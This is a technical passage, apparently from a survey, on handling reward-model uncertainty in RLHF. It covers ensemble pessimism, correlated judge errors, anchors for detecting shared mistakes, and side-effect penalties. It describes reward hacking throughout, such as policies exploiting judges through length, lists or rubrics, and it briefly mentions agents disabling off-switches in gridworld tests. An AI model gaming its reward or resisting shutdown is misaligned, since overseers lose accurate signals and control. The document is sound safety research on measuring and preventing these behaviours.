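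Ten scores in two clumps are far from normal, so the suspect answer shows how well this Gaussian shortcut holds up.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | −2.36 | −4.00 |

The plain answer scores 0.8 at every β because its models agree, and with the exact formula the agent prefers it at any β below about 11. At β = 1, the shortcut is not pessimistic enough about the other answer, because it assumes a symmetric normal curve and the real scores have a long lower tail. At β = 0.4, it is far too pessimistic. For any β below 0.5, it scores that answer below −3, which is lower than any of the ten models did. Adding the next term of the series does not help. At β = 1, κ₃ is −12, so the correction moves the shortcut's result from −1 to −3, further from the exact value of −1.42.

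Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default, because a small ensemble gives very poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. (Their variance estimate divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 4.44 here and slightly increases the shortcut's penalty.) With few models, the exact formula comes out too high on average, and at small β it depends almost entirely on the lowest score. But it can never fall below that score, which makes it the safer choice when β is small and the models' scores form separate clusters. If the rewards have such heavy tails that the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ becomes unstable, Hahami and colleagues suggest a quantile or tail average instead.

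If a designer uses the KL penalty's weight in training as β in the formula, λ is fixed at 1/(2β) and there is nothing left to tune. Hahami and colleagues do this only for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the KL weight controls how far the policy may move, while the formula's β controls how far to distrust the reward. The default can also be severe, since β = 0.05 sets λ to 10, and a variance of just 0.1 then lowers a response's score by one point.

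### When uncertainty raises the score

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed, which makes uncertainty attractive. With a fixed reward and a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. One way to interpret this is to treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that the response is "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives the same policy as an effective reward of

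$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

High scores now dominate the average. For a normal distribution the result is μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the suspect answer's score to 1.78 at β = 1. If the reference policy produces the two answers equally often, the best policy picks the suspect one 55% of the time under the mean, 10% under the pessimistic formula and 73% under the optimistic one.

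Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic version as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, given this reading of $e^{r/\beta}$ and no concern for robustness. The result depends mostly on that reading, because the bonus appears only when the averaging happens after the exponential. Averaging the usual training objective itself over the uncertainty gives the plain mean, as in the earlier proof about expected reward.

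A bonus for uncertainty is useful for exploration, and some reinforcement learning methods include one for that reason. It could also help choose which responses people should label next. But in training against a learned reward, it rewards the policy for finding responses on which the reward models disagree, and these are the most likely to be exploits.

### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of the first three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model for evaluation. Their main experiments used proxy reward models with only 44 million parameters. They also ran versions in which 25% of the training labels were wrong, which is closer to the noise in real human data.

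An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model, whichever rule combined the scores. With best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation when they took the minimum score or penalised variance. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles improved best-of-n performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Adding this penalty to either rule did not reduce performance.

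These results were encouraging, and they held for larger models and datasets within the range the researchers tried. But the reward models were tiny by today's standards, and the labels came from a gold model, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, so they did not include the mistakes people make when labelling.

### Tests on models of seven and eight billion parameters

The choice of rule looks less important in a comparison on larger models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies starting from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders.

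The paper's own method, InfoRM, compresses each response into a narrow internal representation. Training encourages this representation to predict people's preferences and penalises it for keeping any other information about the response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won against policies trained with other rewards, on prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers. A lower percentage means the other policy did better.

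| Starting model | One reward model | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | One model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6 | 54.3 | 49.1 | 53.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.6 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.7 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 29.7 |

Without a KL penalty, every ensemble did better than the single reward model, as in the 2023 experiments. The best rule depended on the starting model, so pessimism was not always better than averaging. The minimum did best for both Llama models, and the plain mean did best for Mistral and Qwen. The same rules did best on prompts that ask for help with ordinary tasks.

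On the harmlessness prompts, an ordinary KL penalty on a single reward model worked better than any of the ensembles. With Qwen, it beat InfoRM in 37.8% of comparisons and lost in 29.7%, and the rest were ties. The ensembles did better on the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM won 35% to 56% of comparisons against them and 62% to 71% against the policies with a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is too restrictive because it ties the policy to the reference model word by word. They also found that harmlessness prompts were more prone to reward hacking, so a tight restriction probably helps more there.

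The comparison with ensembles is indirect, since the methods were each compared with InfoRM rather than with each other. It also leaves out an ensemble with a KL penalty, the combination that worked best in 2023. GPT-4 is also a proxy for human judgement, so a policy that learned to produce responses that GPT-4 favours would look good here.

Miao and colleagues then added a penalty of their own. It measures how far a response's representation s lies from those of the starting model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

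$$\tilde r = \hat r - \gamma \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The square root has the same form as the uncertainty from a Bayesian last layer, and Miao and colleagues show that the penalty amounts to pessimism. With Llama 2, the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons against plain InfoRM and lost 16.3% on harmlessness prompts. The gap was smaller on helpfulness prompts, with 28.2% won and 24.2% lost, because there was less reward hacking to prevent.

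### Reducing the risk of a bad training run

Another way to be pessimistic is to scale the KL penalty instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its estimated reward. The policy can then move freely where the reward models agree but has to stay close to the reference policy where they disagree.

Banerjee and colleagues say that this favours responses with a high ratio of reward to variance. That can't be quite right, because adding 100 to every reward changes all the ratios but leaves the problem the same. Solving the problem with a multiplier ν for the condition that probabilities sum to 1 gives

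$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1.$$

A response's probability relative to the reference policy depends on how far its reward exceeds the threshold ν, divided by the reward's variance. If the variance is very large, the right-hand side approaches −1, so the response keeps about 37% of its probability under the reference policy. Subtracting a variance penalty from the reward would instead push that probability to zero. Scaling the KL penalty is therefore gentler on responses that the reference policy already produces, including any bad ones.

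For each of seven pairings of a language model and a source of rewards, the researchers trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the scaled one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned from an ensemble of ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters judged the results. The other two language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, learned from larger language models prompted to give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value. The researchers judged the results of these six pairings by the midpoint of the same scoring model's range, so those tests could not reveal an error in the scorer.

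The average reward was statistically the same with both penalties, but they differed in how often training ended with a policy worse than the reference policy. For GPT-2, that risk fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral, it fell from 36% to 7% with one scorer, but only from 48% to 41% with another. Banerjee and colleagues report all seven reductions as significant, but the three smallest are not convincing, because a standard test with 80 runs per method gives a p-value of about 0.2 for each.

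They also prove that a simplified version of the method never increases this risk, assuming that errors in the reward average zero and are independent between responses. This assumption covers random errors from training a reward model, but not systematic ones such as a general preference for longer answers.

### A weaker result from small simulated worlds

A more dramatic result comes from Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which involves no language models. The agent moves around a grid where the goal pays 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and a few trap squares pay 4 points that the true reward does not endorse. Five estimates of each action's value supply one kind of uncertainty, $\sigma_m$, and the disagreement among three simulated annotators supplies another, $\sigma_h$. The agent then picks the action with the highest

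$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)},$$

with λ = 2 and both weights, a and b, at 0.5. On a grid of ten squares by ten, visits to the traps in the last 100 episodes fell from 4,289.5 for a standard agent to 274, a reduction of 93.6%.

There are good reasons to discount this figure. By design, one of the three annotators is much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so the method receives a signal of where the traps are. Another table also gives different counts, 141 and 10 visits, for the same size of grid. On a smaller grid, the agent's true return of −4.0 equals 40 step penalties, the maximum for an episode, which suggests that it avoided the traps but never reached the goal. Yet its observed return there was 9.1, about what a direct walk to the goal would earn. The difference between the two returns is 13.1, but the paper reports a gap of 3.2.

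The rule also has a flaw, because dividing by a number above 1 lowers a positive value but raises a negative one. If the two kinds of uncertainty add up to 1, an action worth −3 on average gets a score of −3/2 = −1.5, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certainly worth −2. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the value is positive. Values are often negative in a world with step penalties, and reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero.

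One still useful finding is that, on the smaller grid, estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them in the score barely helped. The agent visited the trap 13.5 times, compared with 16.2 for the standard agent. Adjusting the score only for disagreement among the value estimates reduced visits to 4. Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. In one, the standard agents' returns climbed to about 350, while the discounting agent's stayed near 110, the level that a separately trained reference policy reached while walking smoothly.

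### What pessimism costs

The variance rule can reduce the average reward. Suppose the estimated reward of a new kind of answer is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and a familiar answer is certain to be worth 0.8. The new answer is better by 1.2 points on average and has a 73% chance of being better, but an agent using the variance rule rejects it for any λ above 0.3.

The experiments mostly show no such loss from caution. In Coste and colleagues' tests, a single reward model was already over-optimising, so caution removed more harm than benefit. The loss should appear when the reward model is good or the optimisation is light. Banerjee and colleagues likewise note that an ordinary policy may earn more than their method when the estimated rewards are close to the true ones.

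The other drawback is a bias towards the familiar, which would also keep the lava-avoiding robot away from a pot of gold. Most of the comparisons that reward models learn from involve outputs of earlier policies, so a pessimistic policy stays near old behaviour even when something better is available. This bias can perpetuate itself, because a policy that never produces a new kind of response never gets labels for it, and the uncertainty stays high. Singha warns that heavy discounting may suppress useful exploration in work such as scientific discovery. An agent can escape this loop if it can consult a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the same situation.

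Pessimism can also make an agent perform worse without making it much safer. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that using an ensemble's minimum score can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. In that case, the lowest score is mostly noise, and the agent rejects good responses because of it.

### Choosing how pessimistic to be

It helps to check before training whether the uncertainty differs between candidate responses to the same prompt. If every candidate has the same variance, subtracting it from the reward changes nothing, and scaling the KL penalty by it gives an ordinary KL penalty. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the range of allowed scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainties became more alike and the benefit shrank. Final rewards varied 4.5 times as much between runs under the ordinary penalty as under the scaled one with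 the wide range, but only 1.8 times as much with the narrow range.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the gap between two means but quadruples the variances, so the same λ becomes twice as strict. Designers should therefore standardize the rewards before comparing values of λ. A quantile avoids this problem because it doubles along with the scores. Measuring the variance of a response's lead over a reference response, instead of its raw score, also helps because any constant offset between reward models then cancels.

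The designer has to choose the strength, λ, by testing against a better judge than the reward models. For best-of-n, the designer can repeat the selection with several values of λ, starting from zero, and have people compare the winners with ordinary responses. The smallest λ at which quality stops falling as the number of candidates grows is a reasonable choice. For reinforcement learning, the designer should vary λ together with the KL penalty, because both constrain the policy and a value that works for one alone may be too high once the other is added. The right values may also change during training. Singha used a fixed strength and notes that it could be too harsh early on, when the agent still has to explore, and too weak later.

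Miao and colleagues propose monitoring the share of outlier responses between human checks, which takes less effort than the checks themselves. A response is an outlier if its representation is so far from those of the starting model's responses that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should be as far away. In their experiments, this share stayed low at first and rose sharply when reward hacking began, so they use it to tune settings and decide when to stop training. The method worked only with InfoRM's representation; in a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. GPT-4 also labelled which responses were hacked, so people should check a sample of the flagged responses.

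If λ is too small, the combined score keeps rising while people's ratings fall. If it is too large, the policy's responses hardly differ from the reference policy's and ratings stay flat, even on prompts where the reward models all score another answer higher.

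## Testing for mistakes that all the reward estimates share

No rule for combining scores can catch a bad response that every reward model scores highly, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. To find a shared mistake, the designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble.

### Five faults that ensembles did not remove

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models built on one pre-trained model are too alike. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of these five models into five reward models, using different seeds, for a total of 25. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks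 were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. But on the first two tasks, reward models from different pre-training runs gave their highest scores to different candidates out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to score each other's top candidates too highly.

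Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and did best when each member had its own pre-training run. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model higher than the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pre-training run and 90% for one whose members were pre-trained separately. Separate pre-training runs also made over-optimisation much rarer in reinforcement learning.

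However, five faults remained even with the more varied ensembles. The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the training responses were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the Reddit data, and the policy exaggerated this small preference far beyond anything in the data. The news summaries, which the researchers rewarded for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers.

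Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles disagree mostly about close calls and much less about responses far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way. T5 is an old model, but newer reward models also share faults. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, and all five favored a user's wrong answer more than 24% of the time. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of computer-use agents, each individual judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task.

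### How much error averaging removes

In August, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what shared errors do to an ensemble under optimisation. Their "judges" include both reward models and language models that score responses when prompted. Suppose J judges score on a common scale, and each judge's error has mean zero and variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

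$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second grows towards ρσ². Since J independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/J, the effective number of judges is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. A thousand such judges would still count as fewer than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

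Two other papers measured the correlation for language models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had answered. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
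|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The three frontier models in the third row each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They came from three companies, so using judges from several providers is not enough to make their mistakes independent.

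The effective number is useful as a warning, but it is a poor measure to optimize. The mixed panel in the last row had the highest effective number, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues concentrated the errors in the judges most swayed by the order of the responses. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but majority decisions became less reliable.

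### What a search can exploit

Best-of-n makes the remaining error worse, because the winning response is likely to be one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab assume that the average error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They then prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log n},$$

where $\bar b$ is a constant offset that the judges add to every response to the prompt. This offset inflates the score but does not change which candidate wins.

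The proof is short. Apart from the offset, the overstatement is the winner's own error, which cannot exceed the largest of the n average errors $z_1, \dots, z_n$. For any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave and the largest exponential is no greater than the sum of them all. The second uses the tail assumption. Setting λ = √(2 log n / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

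The table gives the bound for five judges with σ = 1 and no offset.

| Error correlation | Effective number | Bound at n = 16 | Bound at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

With independent errors, the bound would not reach 1.8 until n = 4,096. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more judges could not lower the last figure from 2.9 to below 2.6.

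The winner can also be worse than the best available candidate, by at most 2√(2v log n) on average. Actual losses may be much smaller than both bounds. In simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. Reinforcement learning may also break the assumption that errors average zero, because training can move the policy towards responses that the judges consistently overrate.

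### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If the judges have no separate offsets, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores for a response, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding this to v gives exactly σ², so disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes and contains no information about the part that remains. For example, five judges with an average disagreement of 0.08 could be accurate and independent (σ² = 0.1, ρ = 0), with a variance of 0.02 in their average error. They could also be inaccurate and alike (σ² = 1, ρ = 0.9), with a variance of 0.92.

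More elaborate statistics cannot solve this problem. Write each judge's score for response y as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y),$$

where q is the true quality, $b_j$ the judge's offset for the prompt and $e_j$ the error. Take any function h(y) that averages zero over the candidate responses. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Every score stays the same, so anything computed from the scores also stays the same, although the true quality is now different.

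Suppose all five judges score a long answer +1 and a short one −1, and the policy produces both equally often. The judges may be exactly right. Or the short answer may be worth +1 and the long one −1, with every judge overrating the long answer by 2 and underrating the short one by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about the form of the errors.

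Even when some judge is right, the scores may not show which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer.

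Discarding responses on which the judges disagree is risky because it leaves their shared mistakes in the data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that it may also remove a response that one judge correctly flagged as unsafe.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of up to five reward models from three families on 120 grade-school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and an exact comparison with the known solution showed which were right. Choosing the candidate with the highest mean score across all five models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. The best possible result was about 37%, because the other problems had no correct candidate.

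Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overstated the winner's quality less. None of the more elaborate rules chose reliably better answers than the plain mean. These rules included the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and CARE, which is designed to model the judges' shared errors.

These are modest results from a narrow test. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and all the models were small. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use their theory to derive a guarantee for the maths problems, but with 80 pairs of answers the guarantee was too loose to rule out even the worst possible outcome. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

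### A test procedure

The designer first needs at least two external checks, called anchors, that are unlikely to share the judges' mistakes. For code or mathematics, one can be a program that runs tests or compares answers. For open-ended writing, one should usually be new human labels on the responses that the optimised policy produces. Another reward model is a weaker anchor, especially if it was trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues used an evaluator trained on the same preferences as their reward models, and it missed some over-optimisation that a separately trained language model detected.

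An anchor should also use different criteria from the reward estimates it checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained to satisfy a rubric, a written list of criteria. Even when training used a stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. A second judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

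Before training, the designer can screen the judges for known flaws, for example by inserting a wrong answer into the user's message and checking whether the scores shift in favour of that answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published tricks a policy learns to exploit against a given judge. It is also sensible to test the detection method. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that plants known biases in a judge, so the designer can see whether the method finds them.

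The main test is a plot of quality against optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, the designer draws one set of 1,024 candidates for each prompt, then selects a winner from the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates and from the full set. Reusing the same candidates keeps sampling noise from looking like an effect of n. For reinforcement learning, checkpoints at increasing KL divergence take the place of n. At each point the designer records the ensemble's score, the judges' disagreement and both anchors. The human labellers should not know which response came from which point. The plot shows over-optimisation if the ensemble's score keeps rising after the anchors start to fall.

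More labels make a real drop in preference easier to distinguish from noise. If people prefer the selected response to an ordinary one 60% of the time at one point and 55% at the next, the drop is only 1.4 standard errors with 400 labels per point, but 2.8 with 1,500 per point.

| As optimisation increases | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble's score and both anchors rise | No harmful shared error at this pressure | Stay within the tested range |
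| Both anchors fall and disagreement rises | The judges make different mistakes | Try a more pessimistic rule |
| Both anchors fall and disagreement stays low | The judges share a mistake | Stop earlier and label these responses |
| One anchor rises and the other falls | An anchor is wrong, or they measure different things | Have people read the responses |

The case in the last row is common enough to plan for. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Averaging the scores of anchors that disagree like this would produce a number with no clear meaning. Until people have found the cause of the disagreement, the designer should stop optimising as soon as any anchor's score starts to fall.

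Two anchors can also give a rough estimate of v. A single anchor is not enough, because its own noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. For each of m prompts, the designer takes two random candidates and computes how much the ensemble's score minus the anchor's score changes from one to the other. If $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$ are these changes for the two anchors, the estimate is

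$$\hat v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}.$$

Taking differences removes the offsets, and multiplying the two changes makes independent anchor errors average out. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with one anchor whose noise variance was 1, and 0.62 with two such anchors.

The anchors' errors must be unrelated both to each other and to the judges' errors. Writing $\bar e$ for the judges' average error and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the anchors' errors, the estimate actually approaches

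$$v - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

If both anchors overrate long answers exactly as the judges do, and there are no other errors, all four terms are equal and the estimate is zero. The test then fails to detect the shared bias, so a program or careful human labels make better anchors than two more language models.

### When the true reward lies outside every hypothesis

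The hardest shared mistake to notice arises when none of the reward functions under consideration is close to the true one. More data may then make the agent more confident without making it right. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about people who choose between a long and a short answer. One predicts that they choose the long answer 80% of the time, and the other predicts 40%. In fact people care about accuracy, which neither hypothesis mentions, and they choose the long answer half the time. After 100 choices split evenly, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis are

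$$\left(\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.8\times 0.2}\right)^{50} = 1.5^{50},$$

or about 640 million to one. The agent is now almost certain that people mildly prefer short answers. Its uncertainty has vanished, so neither a pessimistic rule nor a question that compares the two hypotheses will help.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) points out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. None of the robot's hypotheses involve distance from people, so an ordinary learning method treats the push as evidence about something else, such as how close the arm should be to the table.

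The remedy is to check how well even the best hypothesis predicts what people do. In the example above, the second hypothesis predicts about 400 long answers in 1,000 choices, with a standard deviation of 15. A count of 500 is more than six standard deviations above that prediction, so the agent should doubt both hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) builds a similar check into a robot. The robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's input and learns less from the input when none explains it well.

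This check has two weaknesses. First, a poor fit may result from a wrong model of the person instead of a missing hypothesis, and the check cannot distinguish the two. Second, and more important for language models, a flexible set of hypotheses nearly always contains one that fits. A large reward model can fit most of its training comparisons even if it has learned to reward length instead of accuracy.

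To find mistakes that all the reward models share, the designer should collect new comparisons that separate features that usually go together. If accurate answers are usually long, for example, people could compare short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones. The most informative cases are those where every reward model confidently predicts one choice and several people independently make the other. The designer can then ask those people for their reasons, which may involve something that no reward model represents.

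## Protecting what the reward leaves out, including other people's interests

A designer can add a missing feature to the reward once somebody notices it, but by then the agent may already have done damage, such as breaking a vase. Several methods are designed to make an agent careful with things that nobody thought to mention.

The simplest approach uses the prior, which Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016, that a random change is more often bad than good. For an agent that maximises expected reward and never learns more, this prior is equivalent to a penalty on change. For example, if knocking over an unmentioned object is worth −1 with probability 0.7 and +1 with probability 0.3, the penalty is 0.4 per object. The designer still has to measure the size of a change, because a fixed penalty would be the same for chipping a cup as for setting fire to a kitchen.

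Uncertainty can make an agent careful even when changes are as likely to be good as bad, provided the agent will later find out what people want. Suppose people are equally likely to want a vase for flowers or its pieces for a mosaic. An agent that leaves the vase intact can satisfy either wish, for an expected reward of 1, while one that breaks it can satisfy only the second, for an expected reward of 0.5. This is why the agent that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli studied preserves its ability to satisfy different goals.

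### Staying able to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this argument into an extra reward. Their agent treats its current task as the first of two in the same environment and doesn't know what the second will be. In each state s it receives a bonus of

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

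Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach i from s. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away has a value of about 0.90, and a goal the agent can no longer reach has a value of 0. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The researchers made every state equally likely to be the next goal. They then set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its current task.

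An older approach gives the agent a bonus only for staying able to return to the starting state. This fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action. In the gridworld with the box, even the careful route leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to return to the exact starting state. The agent loses the whole bonus whichever way it pushes the box, so it takes the quick route and wedges the box in the corner. The future-task agent pushes the box to the side because some future tasks involve moving it.

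The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it, and the unwanted behaviour is taking the dish off the belt. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against the walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
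| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| The same, with a neural network's estimates | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without a baseline, the future-task agent takes the person's food away, because food that has been eaten can't be used in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, which means changing what would happen by default for a purpose other than the task. In their smallest example, the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 by default, but the agent can block the move. If it does, both states remain reachable and its later bonus is proportional to F(0) + γF(1), where F(s) is the probability that people will want state s. If it doesn't, the bonus is proportional to F(1) alone. At γ = 0.99, the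 agent blocks the change unless people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

The remedy is to give the agent no credit for a future task beyond what the default course of events would have allowed. If s′ is the state that the world would have reached by now under a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, then in a deterministic world the agent's credit for task i becomes

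$$\min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big).$$

No behaviour can earn more than $V_i^*(s')$ at any moment, and following the baseline earns exactly that, so an agent without a task has no reason to interfere. Chance events complicate this. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and still protect the vase on the others. To do this, it would need to know what would have happened on each occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know this outside a simulator.

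### Preserving the ability to pursue other rewards

*Attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in what the agent could achieve if it had a different reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and computed $Q_i(s,a)$, the most that it could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

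$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so it contained no information about vases or people. The researchers used 30 of these functions, and five were enough in one of the gridworlds. They think so few suffice because damage tends to make many different goals harder to achieve at once.

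The random rewards serve as a sample of what the true reward might be, but the agent doesn't average over them. The penalty uses the absolute value of each change, so an action that makes half of the goals easier and the other half harder by the same amount is penalized even though the average stays the same. The variance rule for ensembles similarly penalizes good surprises. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

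The method was tested in five small worlds, each with a different behavior to avoid. The agent should not wedge a box in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off-switch, put a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
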